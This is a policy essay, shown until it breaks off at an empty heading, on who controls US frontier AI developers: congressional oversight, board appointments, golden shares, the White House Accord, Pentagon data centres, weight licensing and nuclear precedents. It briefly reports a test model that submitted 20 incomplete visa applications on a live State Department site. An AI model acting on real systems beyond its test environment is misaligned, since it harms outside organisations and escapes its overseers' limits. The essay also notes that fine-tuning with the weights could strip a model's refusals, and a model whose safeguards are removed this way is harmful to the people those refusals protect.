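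Since 1980 US law has required the executive to keep the congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed", with exceptions for the most sensitive operations. After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration told only a few members of Congress about its warrantless surveillance programme, and those members couldn't discuss it with most of their colleagues or staff. The duty is therefore weakest when the executive most wants secrecy, as it probably would if it used AI for domestic surveillance.

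A similar committee for military AI would still clearly improve on the present arrangement. The duty to inform would have to cover companies as well as the department. Congress could make that duty a condition of any large AI agreement, and a statute would override Executive Order 14438 where the two conflict, except for valid claims of privilege. The committee would also need engineers who can test a model, or it would depend on the companies to explain their own reports. To avoid the atomic committee's fate, Congress could limit how long members serve and require a public version of each annual report, including the rules on permitted uses.

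## Who appoints the people in charge?

Even if Congress received every contract and test result, it could still have no say in who runs an AI developer. Much of a government's control over its army comes from choosing the commanders, as Spain's ministers did once they controlled officers' promotions. In a company, the directors hire and fire the chief executive, and whoever holds most of the votes chooses the directors.

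### Who chooses the directors now

No public official chooses a director at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or SpaceX. At Anthropic, much of the power to choose directors belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust elects directors through a special class of shares, and Anthropic designed it to choose a majority of the board eventually. The trustees pick their own successors. This gives the board some protection from investors who want to drop a costly limit, but voters have no more say over the trustees than over the chief executive. Anthropic also said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent.

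The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, appoints and can remove every director of the company that runs OpenAI's business. It owned only about a quarter of the company after the October 2025 restructuring, so its power comes from special voting rights. Most of the same people sit on both boards, so the foundation's directors largely supervise themselves. OpenAI's history also gives some reason to doubt that the foundation can use its power. In November 2023 the charity's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, investors demanded his return, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

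The elected attorneys general of Delaware and California have power over charities and could have opposed OpenAI's restructuring. Delaware's attorney general made it a condition that the company's directors consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide questions of safety and security. Neither official has the same power over the other three developers, because no charity controls them.

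Founders dominate the remaining two companies. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold slightly more than half of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company, through shares that carry ten votes each. Musk had roughly four-fifths of the votes at SpaceX before it took over xAI. Founders with that many votes can replace any director who opposes them, so the board can do little more than advise them.

A stock-market listing changes less than one might expect. Page and Brin have kept control of Google for more than 20 years since it listed. Anthropic filed its listing documents in October 2026 (photo caption in Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*), and its shares began trading the next month. Its new shareholders probably care more about profit than its early backers did, but anyone seeking a supermajority against the trust would also have to organise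 many more of them.

Anthropic's listing makes it much easier for shareholders to sue. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with at least 2% of the company can normally sue over that balance, and 2% of Anthropic was worth roughly $19 billion at its last private valuation. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough. Many pension funds and rich individuals could now sue, whether they think Anthropic neglects its public purpose or sacrifices too much profit.

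### What the Super Intelligence Force can order

In government, the president appoints the officials who deal with AI developers, and the Senate must confirm the most senior. The defense secretary and his under secretaries need Senate confirmation, as did the civilian commissioners who once ran the atomic energy programme, but the White House chief of staff and the president's "AI czar" do not.

On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael from the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), they report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. All four hold other posts that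 require Senate confirmation (Clayton's hearing was in July), but the Senate had no vote on their roles in the Force.

Clayton probably has little power to give developers orders in his new role. Trump's announcement didn't say what authority the Force would have, and El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing that let the Force enforce the safety pledge AI companies had just signed. MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* quotes Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who welcomed Clayton's appointment, complaining that "we still do not know what authority this new role will have".

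The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, and its recommendations are due 120 days later, in mid-February. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, including "model control and accountability". The Force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, one of the questions in the charter is whether the law should require developers to report security breaches and attempts to get round their safeguards, so the Force probably cannot compel them to do so now.

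The Force has still tried to give orders. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. Hoefer reports that the Force then said developers "must immediately disclose" such incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes its leaders as warning that delay "will not be tolerated". Clayton said he had told Anthropic to help the affected organisations repair their systems, and called the government the "cop on the beat" (MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*, 2026). But police enforce laws passed by a legislature, whereas the incident-response practices that three federal agencies published the day after the Force's first meeting are voluntary. Anthropic had reported the episode itself.

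The leaders' other jobs give them more power than the Force does. Ferguson's agency can demand documents and sue companies that deceive consumers. The Justice Department has set up its own task force to coordinate prosecutions and lawsuits involving AI and to liaise with Clayton's, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Michael can influence who gets defence work, and the Force has also put him in charge of designing the system developers use to report incidents. Anthropic would report its failures through a system designed by the official who wrote the case for excluding the company and still calls it a supply-chain risk.

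Ferguson's membership is also awkward because Congress meant the FTC to be independent. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the president remove FTC commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump dismissed a Democratic commissioner, Rebecca Slaughter, without claiming any of these. That September the Court let the dismissal take effect while it considered *Trump v. Slaughter*, in which the administration asked it to overrule the 1935 decision. At the hearing in December, most of the justices sounded sympathetic to the president.

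Even a temporary order of this kind weakens a regulator, because a commissioner who may spend a year or more out of office while judges consider her dismissal has a good reason not to rule against a company the president favours. In another case in May 2025, the Court suggested that the central bank, the Federal Reserve, was different because of its unusual structure and history, but that argument would be difficult to make for a new AI agency. Its designers should probably assume that the president will be able to dismiss its commissioners. Congress could discourage dismissals by requiring the president to publish his reasons, and by having the agency's technical staff report to Congress as well as to the commissioners.

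### Putting public appointees inside a company

Governments have also placed their own people, or their own veto, inside private companies. The main examples differ in who makes the choice and what it allows them to stop:

| Arrangement | Who appoints | What it can block | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union Pacific railway, from 1862 | The US president named two directors, and from 1864 five of 20 | Nothing without other directors' votes | Insiders overcharged the railway for its construction |
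| Comsat, a satellite company, from 1962 | The president named three of 15 directors, with Senate consent | Nothing without other directors' votes | Comsat remained a commercial company, and Lockheed Martin bought it in 2000 |
| U.S. Steel's golden share, 2025 | The president or his delegate uses the share and can name a director | Some plant closures, moving jobs or production abroad, cuts in promised investment | The company dropped a plan to stop processing steel at an Illinois plant |
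| BAE Systems' special share | A British minister holds the share | Changes to limits on foreign shareholders and to rules on directors' nationality | The company has stayed under British control |
| China's special management shares | A state-backed investor with about 1% can name a director | Varies by company; the main concern is online content | The state got a seat at the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's owner |
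| Security directors at foreign-owned US contractors | The company proposes them and the Pentagon approves them | The foreign owner's access to secrets | Foreign-owned companies can do classified work |

Union Pacific's experience is discouraging because the president appointed some of its directors and Congress gave them good access, but neither measure prevented corruption. From 1864 at least one of these government directors sat on every committee. The railway's leading shareholders hired Crédit Mobilier, a construction company they controlled, and had the railway pay it far more than the work cost. One of the government directors, Congressman James Brooks, obtained Crédit Mobilier shares through his son-in-law, and the House censured him in 1873.

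Comsat's three public directors caused no comparable scandal. President Johnson's first choices included George Meany, the country's most powerful trade union leader. But Congress gave the directors no veto, and their powers over the company's prices and services were less clear than those of outside regulators.

The golden share in U.S. Steel has already changed one of the company's decisions. The Trump administration demanded the share in return for letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. In September 2025 U.S. Steel told workers in Granite City, Illinois, that it would stop processing steel slabs there. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly warned the chief executive that Trump would use the share, and the company reversed its plan within days. The government owned none of the ordinary stock and didn't need to win a board vote.

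The British government's special share in BAE Systems lets a minister stop a foreign buyer from taking control, but gives the minister no say in which weapons the company makes or sells. The government controls exports through licences and influences designs as a customer. A similar share in an AI developer could prevent it from moving its headquarters or selling itself to a foreign state. This would protect the country's access to the technology without giving voters any influence over how the company uses it.

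The Chinese shares show why a formal veto may sometimes be unnecessary. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of three board seats. The other two directors could outvote the official in that seat, but they have strong reasons to listen to him because China's government can fine the company, remove its apps or detain its executives. A government that copied the 1% stake could not expect the same obedience in a country where a company can sue the state and win.

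Security directors are the least known of these devices and probably the most relevant to defence work. When a foreign company owns an American contractor, the Pentagon may require the contractor's board to include "outside directors", who are US citizens with security clearances and no earlier ties to the owner. They usually outnumber the owner's representatives and supervise how the contractor handles secrets. In stricter cases, the owner transfers nearly all its votes to approved Americans and keeps a say only over a few major decisions, such as a sale or merger. If the contractor breaks the agreement, it can lose its clearance and therefore its classified contracts. BAE's large American subsidiary works under such an agreement.

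Congress could require something similar of any developer that runs models on classified networks. Cleared directors could read contracts that ordinary directors can't and check whether the company's published limits appear in them. The weakness is that the Pentagon would approve these directors. It has a good reason to vet people who protect its secrets from foreigners, but it would be choosing its own critics if they also had to report on unlawful or excessive military use. The defence committees in Congress, which have members from both parties, could approve the directors instead.

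### A board of nine

Suppose the government appoints two of a developer's nine directors. If those two vote against training a model they consider too dangerous and the other seven vote for it, the company will train the model. If the government appointed four of the nine and all four voted against, they would still lose by five votes to four.

Suppose the government has no directors on the company's board but holds a golden share, and the company needs the government's consent to train any model above a certain size. Even if the board votes nine to none to train such a model, training can't begin until the government agrees.

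Two government directors have influence on a divided board. If each of the other seven directors voted by coin toss, the two voting together would decide the result about 55% of the time, because the others would split four to three in 70 of the 128 possible ways. Real directors are much less evenly divided, especially if one founder chose them all. The two would nearly always lose at SpaceX, but they might sometimes decide the vote on a board with some members chosen by a trust and others by investors.

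Directors also learn things that the holder of a golden share may not, because they receive the board's papers, question the managers and hear about a project while it is still easy to change. A golden share is therefore much more useful if the company also has to give notice of its plans. Its holder can also only block decisions, so they can veto a new model but can't order the company to repair an old one or hire more safety staff.

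The veto would be harder to draft for AI than for steel, because a steel plant either closes or stays open, while a developer can improve an existing model in many small steps. If the veto covered only training runs above a fixed amount of computing power, a company could split one run into two, and better algorithms would soon let it reach the same capability while staying below the limit. A veto over releasing a model, or over giving another country its weights, would be easier to define but would apply only after the model was trained.

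Who holds the veto matters even more. Trump personally controls the U.S. Steel share while he is president. If he held a similar share in Anthropic, he could block its next model until the company accepted "any lawful use". A safer design would require the agreement of two bodies that answer to different people, such as an agency and a bipartisan commission, and let the company challenge a refusal in court.

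### Whom a director serves

A director of an American company must act with care and loyalty towards the company and its shareholders as a whole, whoever appointed them. Usually the director must also keep the board's discussions confidential. A director appointed by the president to protect the public therefore has two jobs that can conflict.

If a developer found in testing that its new model could help users build weapons, its managers might want to fix the problem quietly before an important sale of shares. A public appointee on the board might think the government should know at once. Staying silent could put people in danger, but reporting the problem without the board's permission could breach the appointee's duty of confidentiality and cost the company billions of dollars. A cautious lawyer would probably advise the appointee to argue for disclosure within the board and resign if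 that failed, which would leave the public without its representative when it needed one.

A statute could change these duties by requiring directors to report certain dangers to a regulator and protecting them from lawsuits when they do. Senator Sanders's bill would let directors put public safety ahead of profit. The condition that Delaware set for OpenAI goes further, but only for decisions about safety and security. If one director has a duty to report, the others may hold their frankest discussions before that director arrives. A golden share avoids the conflict because its holder isn't a director and owes the company no comparable loyalty.

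If the government appointed most of a developer's board, courts might treat the company as part of the government. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court held that Amtrak, the passenger railway, was part of the government for the purposes of the First Amendment. Congress had created Amtrak by a special law to serve public goals, and the government had kept permanent power to appoint a majority of its directors. A developer treated the same way would have to respect its users' constitutional rights, as an agency does. It would probably also find it harder to bring a free speech claim against the president like the one Anthropic made.

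### The Accord's committees and auditors

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence leaves every appointment to the companies. Trump signed the one-page document on 29 September with leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, create an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor, and designate an independent committee of directors to receive all their reports. The committee also has to ensure that "any issues identified are remediated", according to the clause quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

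The companies have since agreed to set up the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, and to have the committees meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Nobody outside the companies has to receive the reports. Trump calls the Accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

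Calling an overseer "independent" may not mean much. Stock exchanges generally treat directors as independent if they have no significant ties to the company, so a founder's old friend can qualify. Musk could remove the members of a committee at SpaceX. The company pays the outside auditor and might replace it after a harsh report. The Accord doesn't provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so a company could also choose an auditor whose tests it expects to pass.

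Companies also choose their financial auditors, and those audits are still useful. But after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created a public board in 2002 to inspect the auditors and made it a crime for executives to certify accounts they know to be false. No equivalent federal safeguards exist for AI audits. Crowell & Moring note that California has passed laws creating a process to validate AI auditors and that Illinois now requires safety audits. The Accord says only that it may make sense to turn its promises into law over time.

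The promises could still have some legal effect. If a company announced that an outside auditor was checking its models when none was, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive. Shareholders might also sue. In 2021 a Delaware judge let Boeing's shareholders sue its directors for failing to monitor aircraft safety before two fatal crashes, and the case settled for $237.5 million. If a committee ignored a written warning from its auditor, shareholders would have similar evidence. But the Boeing settlement went to the company, and the directors' duty to monitor protects the public only when harming the public also harms the company.

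The Accord mostly leaves out military use. It names cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that break into computer systems, but not surveillance or autonomous weapons. A committee could therefore do everything the Accord calls for without looking at the subjects of Anthropic's dispute. Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Reflection all have agreements to put AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, and none of them were among the six signatories.

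The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards. These could help prevent any one company from gaining an advantage by doing less than the others, but Crowell & Moring warn that the arrangement may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued developers for allegedly coordinating to slow AI development. Having a public body set the standards would largely remove the antitrust risk.

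### How Nvidia got its chief executive back

Trump has had more visible influence over one appointment at Nvidia, where he had no legal say, than over any of the committees in his Accord. Jensen Huang, who co-founded the chipmaker and had always run it, resigned on 12 November 2026. Lau and colleagues report that the board was preparing to remove him.

On 17 November the chair of Nvidia's board, Harvey Jones, said directors did "not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO", as quoted in IndustryWeek's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. Trump then publicly urged the company to take Huang back, and Vice President JD Vance contacted directors to urge the same. On 23 November the board voted unanimously to reinstate Huang. Trump told CNBC that the directors had decided to do what his administration wanted, according to Khaama Press' *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention*.

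The board had other reasons to reinstate Huang. Nvidia lost about $1 trillion in market value in the days after he left, and its shares rose 31% on the day he returned. The directors also needed information that the government had, because a board can't investigate Chinese espionage on its own, and it would have been irresponsible not to ask. Nvidia said it had "received input from senior levels of the United States government" and was confident that Huang posed no security risk (The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Board Vote* (2026)).

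But the officials who gave that assurance worked for a president who had already said which answer he wanted. Nvidia did not name them or disclose what they said. According to CityNews' *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO, president* (2026), Trump wrote after the vote that the attorney general had confirmed the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang. Investigations into the company continued. The administration also decides which advanced chips Nvidia may sell to China, and the directors could hardly have forgotten this when the vice president called, even if he never mentioned it. Trump owns Nvidia shares, so he stood to gain from a decision that investors welcomed.

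Nvidia tightened its own supervision by forming a committee of independent directors to oversee national security and export controls and starting a search for a chief compliance officer, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. A separate committee is still investigating whether a foreign intelligence service targeted Huang. Its members must now examine a chief executive they have just voted to bring back, after the president publicly cleared him.

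The Senate would have held a hearing and a vote if Trump had wanted to appoint a deputy under secretary of defense. It had no part in the return of a man who runs the main supplier of the chips that American AI depends on. A golden share would at least have put the president's power in writing, and Congress could have limited that power or a court could have reviewed its use. An unrecorded phone call leaves much less to review. Lau and colleagues quote five Democratic senators as saying that Americans "deserve to know why the president intervened in this extraordinary manner".

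Congress could require senior officials to record and publish their contacts with directors of companies that hold large federal contracts or export licences, with a delay for secret matters. For now, it has to ask the people who took part about those contacts. Huang agreed to appear before House and Senate panels in early December, but Trump and Vance had lobbied the directors, not him. Three days before the reinstatement, Trump signed Executive Order 14438 on congressional requests to federal contractors. Because Nvidia has a Pentagon agreement, the order may also make it harder to question the directors.

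## Does owning the data centres give a government control?

A director whom the government placed on a developer's board would still owe loyalty to the company. A government that owned the computers would avoid that conflict, because it would have no duty to the developer's shareholders. Its control would depend on what it owned and whether the developer could get the same thing elsewhere.

### Land, chips, weights and skill

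An AI service needs a site with electricity, chips, a trained model and people who can improve the model. These often belong to different owners, who have different powers:

| | What the owner can stop | What the owner can inspect | What the owner can run alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and power | Everything on the site, if the lease allows it | Who enters and how much electricity the site uses | Nothing |
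| Chips and buildings | Any job on those machines | How much computing each customer uses, and sometimes what for | Any model with published weights, given power |
| Model weights | New copies, and all use if the owner also runs the service | How the model behaves in tests | Nothing without chips |
| Skill, which belongs to the staff | Future models, by leaving | How the company trained the model | Nothing, though a team could start again elsewhere |

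The landlord has the least precise control, because cutting the electricity stops every customer on the site. The owner of the chips can stop a single job and log the others. Such logs would help with a weakness of the Anthropic arrangement, in which the developer could not see how the military used its model. But if the defence ministry owned the machines, it would also hold the logs, and legislators would still have to ask for them.

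Someone who has both chips and a copy of the weights doesn't need the developer until the model becomes outdated. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. The government owns the computer, OpenAI owns the model, and a contractor runs the laboratory. OpenAI could refuse to supply the next model, but it would presumably struggle to switch off a copy on a classified machine.

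A government can't buy engineers' skill outright, even if it owns the data centres. Trope explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that ordinary federal contracts require a company to keep working during a dispute. That duty doesn't stop the company's engineers from resigning, and other transaction agreements, which the Pentagon uses for many AI deals, need not include it.

### What $46 billion would buy

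In April 2026 the Defense Department asked Congress for $46 billion for "sovereign" AI infrastructure. According to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), it has been buying AI chips in disconnected clusters and wants a shared system instead. The money would pay for computing centres in the United States and abroad, some of them next to the military's regional headquarters, and for small computers in containers that units could take into the field. It falls into three parts:

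| Budget line | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement, Office of the Secretary of Defense | $29.5 billion | The "AI Arsenal": secure data centres on several sites, with their first chips and supercomputers |
| Procurement, Defense Information Systems Agency | $4.2 billion | More AI infrastructure, under a new budget line |
| Operations, Defense Information Systems Agency | $12.3 billion | Operation and maintenance |

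An official quoted in DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* described the AI Arsenal as "foundational, government-owned AI infrastructure". But the budget overview also includes "specific contractor owned contractor operated capabilities" without giving their share. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the department's networks, would evidently have a large part in operating the system, but it could hire companies to do the daily work, as agencies often do.

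By early December Congress had funded none of the $46 billion, all of which the department had put into the $350 billion it wanted through reconciliation. Mesa's *Trump pushes $350B military bill* (2026) reports that House Republicans proposed only $60 billion for defence by that route in July, and that the Senate held no vote on a framework before the midterms. Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said the full package was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026). Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* describes the package as apparently at a dead end.

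The Senate Appropriations Committee moved some of the package into its regular bill. Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists munitions, drones, missile defence and shipbuilding among the areas that would get extra money, but not AI infrastructure. The list isn't exhaustive, so some money for data centres might survive. It would have to be new money, because the account that holds the AI Arsenal has only $213 million in the regular request, compared with $30.5 billion in the reconciliation request, according to the Department of War (2026) procurement tables. None of the 12 annual spending bills had become law by 30 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*.

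The Congressional Research Service quotes the Pentagon's comptroller, its chief financial officer, as saying that the department had requested reconciliation money for things that were "kind of a one-time plus up". A data centre doesn't fit that description, because it needs electricity every day and new chips every few years. If Congress funded data centres only once, the Pentagon's machines would soon be obsolete and it would have to rent computing power again.

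The Pentagon's $46 billion request is large for a government, but it is only about 6% of what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend on capital projects in 2026. Tom's Hardware reported their combined total as about $725 billion in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*.

Jensen Huang told investors in August 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion, including Nvidia's chips. At that price, $46 billion would buy 770 to 920 megawatts. Excluding the operating money leaves $33.7 billion, which would buy 560 to 670 megawatts at the same price. The actual capacity would probably be lower because secure buildings cost more than ordinary ones.

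That is enough to run many models and to train a very good one. OpenAI planned to spend only slightly more, about $50 billion, on all its compute in 2026. So the Pentagon could plausibly afford the machines of a frontier developer, though it would still lack the researchers. But it couldn't stop anyone else from training a model with so small a share of the world's computers, because a developer that disliked the government's terms could rent computers from Amazon or Oracle.

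### Private data centres on federal land

The Army is trying to get computing without asking Congress to pay for it. In March 2026 it conditionally chose two companies to build commercial data centres on its bases, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026). The investment firm Carlyle would use about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss in Texas, and the data centre builder CyrusOne would use about 1,200 acres at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah.

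Truthout's *Wall Street Is Pairing Up With the Army to Build Data Centers* describes proposed 50-year leases. Developers would pay for, build and operate the data centres, and could sell spare capacity to commercial customers. The Army would receive its rent as computing capacity instead of cash. Fort Bliss alone might reach three gigawatts, several times what the $46 billion would buy.

The leases rest on section 2667 of Title 10 of the US Code, which by default lets the Army revoke a lease at any time. But the Army may leave out the revocation clause if it decides this serves national defence or the public interest, and investors will surely ask it to. At Huang's prices, three gigawatts would cost at least $150 billion, and few lenders would risk that on land the Army could take back at any time. Without the clause, the Army would still own the land, but for 50 years it would have little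 say over the machines beyond what it had negotiated at the start.

Congress has less control over rent the Army receives as computing time than over cash rent. Cash rent goes into a special Treasury account, and the Army can spend it only as appropriation acts allow. Computing time goes straight to the Army, and unless the lease requires reports, legislators may not learn how much the Army received or what it ran.

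Members of Congress have mostly worried about issues other than control of the computers. Representative John Garamendi, a Democrat, proposed that the Pentagon be required to study energy, water, noise and supply chains before it signs data centre agreements, according to XYZ.pl's *Pentagon chce centrów danych dla AI. Kongres chce kontroli*. The House defence spending bill requires some scrutiny of proposed data centres on bases, as Picon (2026) reports in *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*. The only regulatory provision in the House Armed Services Committee's bill would ban Chinese-built components, according to Mother Jones' *Trump’s Push to Build Data Centers for the US Military* (2026). The Army called the ban an "unworkable standard" that would drive away $1.3 billion of private capital. Local residents have good reasons to care about water and electricity, but none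 of these measures would determine who may use the computers or for what.

The Energy Department is a civilian landlord with more technical experience. In 2025 it chose four of its sites for private AI data centres, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Savannah River in South Carolina. It also owns supercomputers, including El Capitan at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, which it uses mainly to simulate nuclear weapons. El Capitan cost about $600 million and has roughly 44,000 AI-capable processors, less than half the 100,000 chips in a typical frontier cluster. For newer machines at Oak Ridge, the department agreed to provide the site while the chipmaker AMD and its partners provide equipment and capital, and both sides share the computing. As the government's best AI computers grow, they are therefore relying more on private money and being shared with private companies.

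### Rights in models and weights

Even if the Pentagon had its own data centres, it would need permission to use most leading models. In August 2025 the department published guidance for contracting officers on intellectual property in AI programmes. Trope explains that the department wants enough rights to use, maintain, repair and upgrade a system throughout its life, if necessary without the company that built it. The department learned the need for these rights from its aircraft programmes. In 2006 Congress's auditor reported that the Army and Air Force had limited options for maintaining the C-17, F-22 and C-130J because they had not acquired the technical data.

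The usual rights in software depend mainly on who paid to develop it:

| Who paid, or what kind of product | What the government normally gets |
|---|---|
| The government alone | Unlimited rights to use, change and share the software |
| Government and company | Use, change and sharing for government purposes, normally with unlimited rights after five years |
| The company alone | Restricted use, with narrow rights to copy, change or share |
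| A commercial product | The company's normal commercial licence, unless the two sides negotiate another |

A frontier model is a commercial product that investors paid for, so the Pentagon starts with the weakest position in the table. It can negotiate almost any terms under an "other transaction" agreement, but a developer whose main asset is its weights will want a high price for anything beyond a licence. Lawyers can also argue about whether weights count as software or as data, which has separate rules.

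The right to upgrade a model could turn out to matter more than an "any lawful use" term. Such a term lets an officer ask the model for anything legal, but the model may still refuse. With the weights and a right to modify the model, the department's own engineers could remove many of its refusals by training it a little further on new examples, which costs far less than training a model from scratch. A developer that cares about its limits should therefore read the clause on upgrades as carefully as the one on permitted uses.

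A licence is also harder to enforce when the government has the model in its own data centres. The company would have difficulty finding out that the department had broken the terms if the model was on a classified network. Even if it did find out, it could usually sue the federal government only for money, and a court would be unlikely to order the department to stop.

If the Pentagon had owned the machines that ran Claude in February 2026, it would have kept them when the talks failed and could have loaded a model with published weights the same day. It might also have kept running its copy of Claude and argued about compensation later. But it would have had no right to the next version, and nobody on its staff had built the current one. Trope thinks the department's threats against Anthropic undermined its strategy of negotiating for rights, which depends on companies being willing to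 negotiate.

### The atomic precedent

The United States once put nuclear technology under public ownership. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the nuclear programme from the Army to a commission of five civilians appointed by the president with the Senate's consent. The commission became the sole owner of fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, and of nearly all the plants that could produce it in quantity. Private companies could work in those plants but could not own them.

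Contractors ran most of the commission's plants. The University of California operated Los Alamos, General Electric ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington state, and Union Carbide ran Oak Ridge. Because the state owned the facilities, the government could use industrial skill without giving a company anything to withhold. It could replace a contractor that displeased it and keep the reactors, the plutonium and most of the staff. When the University of California lost its sole contract for Los Alamos in 2006, most employees moved to the new operator.

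Ownership also let civilians see for themselves what weapons they had. When the commissioners took over in January 1947, they inspected the stockpile and found hardly any usable bombs, which seems to have surprised President Truman. For a few years the civilian commission kept custody of the weapons, and the military could get them only if the president ordered the commission to hand them over. The military asked for custody in 1948, and Truman refused.

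A government that passed an AI version of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 would owe compensation to the private companies that own today's data centres. The Army had already built and paid for almost everything that the Atomic Energy Commission took over. Model weights are also harder to control than plutonium, because a thief can copy them, while only a huge plant can make plutonium. Even so, some of the secrets the commission inherited had already leaked. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at wartime Los Alamos, had passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union, which tested its first bomb in 1949.

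The biggest difference is that the Atomic Energy Commission had a monopoly. In 1947, a company could lawfully enrich uranium only by working for the commission. The government could create something similar for AI only by forbidding private ownership of large clusters or requiring a licence for each one. Buying 6% as much equipment as four companies buy in a year gives the government a fallback if its suppliers refuse to work with it, but no power over what they build.

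### Rocky Flats

Rocky Flats, near Denver, made the plutonium cores of American nuclear weapons. The government owned the plant, and Dow Chemical and then Rockwell International ran it. On 6 June 1989, agents from the Federal Bureau of Investigation and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the plant to look for evidence of environmental crimes. Rockwell lost the contract within months. In 1992 it pleaded guilty to ten offences, mostly over its handling of hazardous waste, and paid a fine of $18.5 million.

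The raid was remarkable because one part of the government was searching another part's property. The Energy Department owned Rocky Flats, needed its output and was responsible for much of its safety. It had argued for years that environmental law didn't fully apply to its nuclear sites, until a federal court rejected the argument in a 1984 case about Oak Ridge. Ownership gave the department's officials the right to inspect the plant, but they had little reason to look for problems that would stop production, so investigators from outside the department had to do it.

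AI data centres could produce the same conflict even without public ownership. When xAI faced a legal challenge over permits, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, wrote in a filing that Grok's availability was "a matter of paramount national security", as Mother Jones reports. He said that the military had used Grok in attacks on 2,000 targets in four days of the war with Iran. A ministry that relies on a data centre will tend to defend it against regulators. If the ministry also owned the data centre, it would have more reason to defend it, and it might have legal immunities if the site were on a military base.

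### Private reactors and a British reversal

The US government's full monopoly on atomic energy lasted eight years. By 1954 Britain and the Soviet Union were building reactors to generate electricity, American utilities wanted to do the same, and President Eisenhower preferred private investment to a larger public power industry. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies own reactors under licence from the Atomic Energy Commission, although the government kept title to the fuel until 1964. The government had less need to own everything once it could set conditions on licences and revoke them.

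But the commission now had to both promote nuclear power and regulate it. Critics thought it usually put promotion first, and in 1974 Congress gave licensing to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Licensing is probably the more useful part of the precedent for AI, since it would cover the other 94% of the machines, but it needs a regulator that doesn't buy or sell computing.

Britain moved the management of its nuclear warhead work from private contractors to the state. Its Atomic Weapons Establishment designs and builds the country's warheads, and from 1993 contractors managed it while the state owned the sites. By 2020 a consortium of Lockheed Martin, Serco and Jacobs held the contract. That January the National Audit Office reported that a new warhead assembly plant at Burghfield would cost about £1.8 billion, up from £734 million, and open six years late. The contract's terms meant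 the Ministry of Defence had to pay much of the extra cost. In November the government announced it would end the contract, and the ministry took full ownership of the operating company in July 2021.

The stated reason was to simplify the relationship and let the ministry respond faster. The dispute was therefore about management and value for money, and nobody suggested that the contractors had refused to build a weapon. The business was easy to take back because the state already owned the sites and the operating company passed to the ministry intact, with its staff. Those staff had no other British employer for warhead work, whereas an AI developer's staff could all find new jobs within a week.

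### An army with its own income

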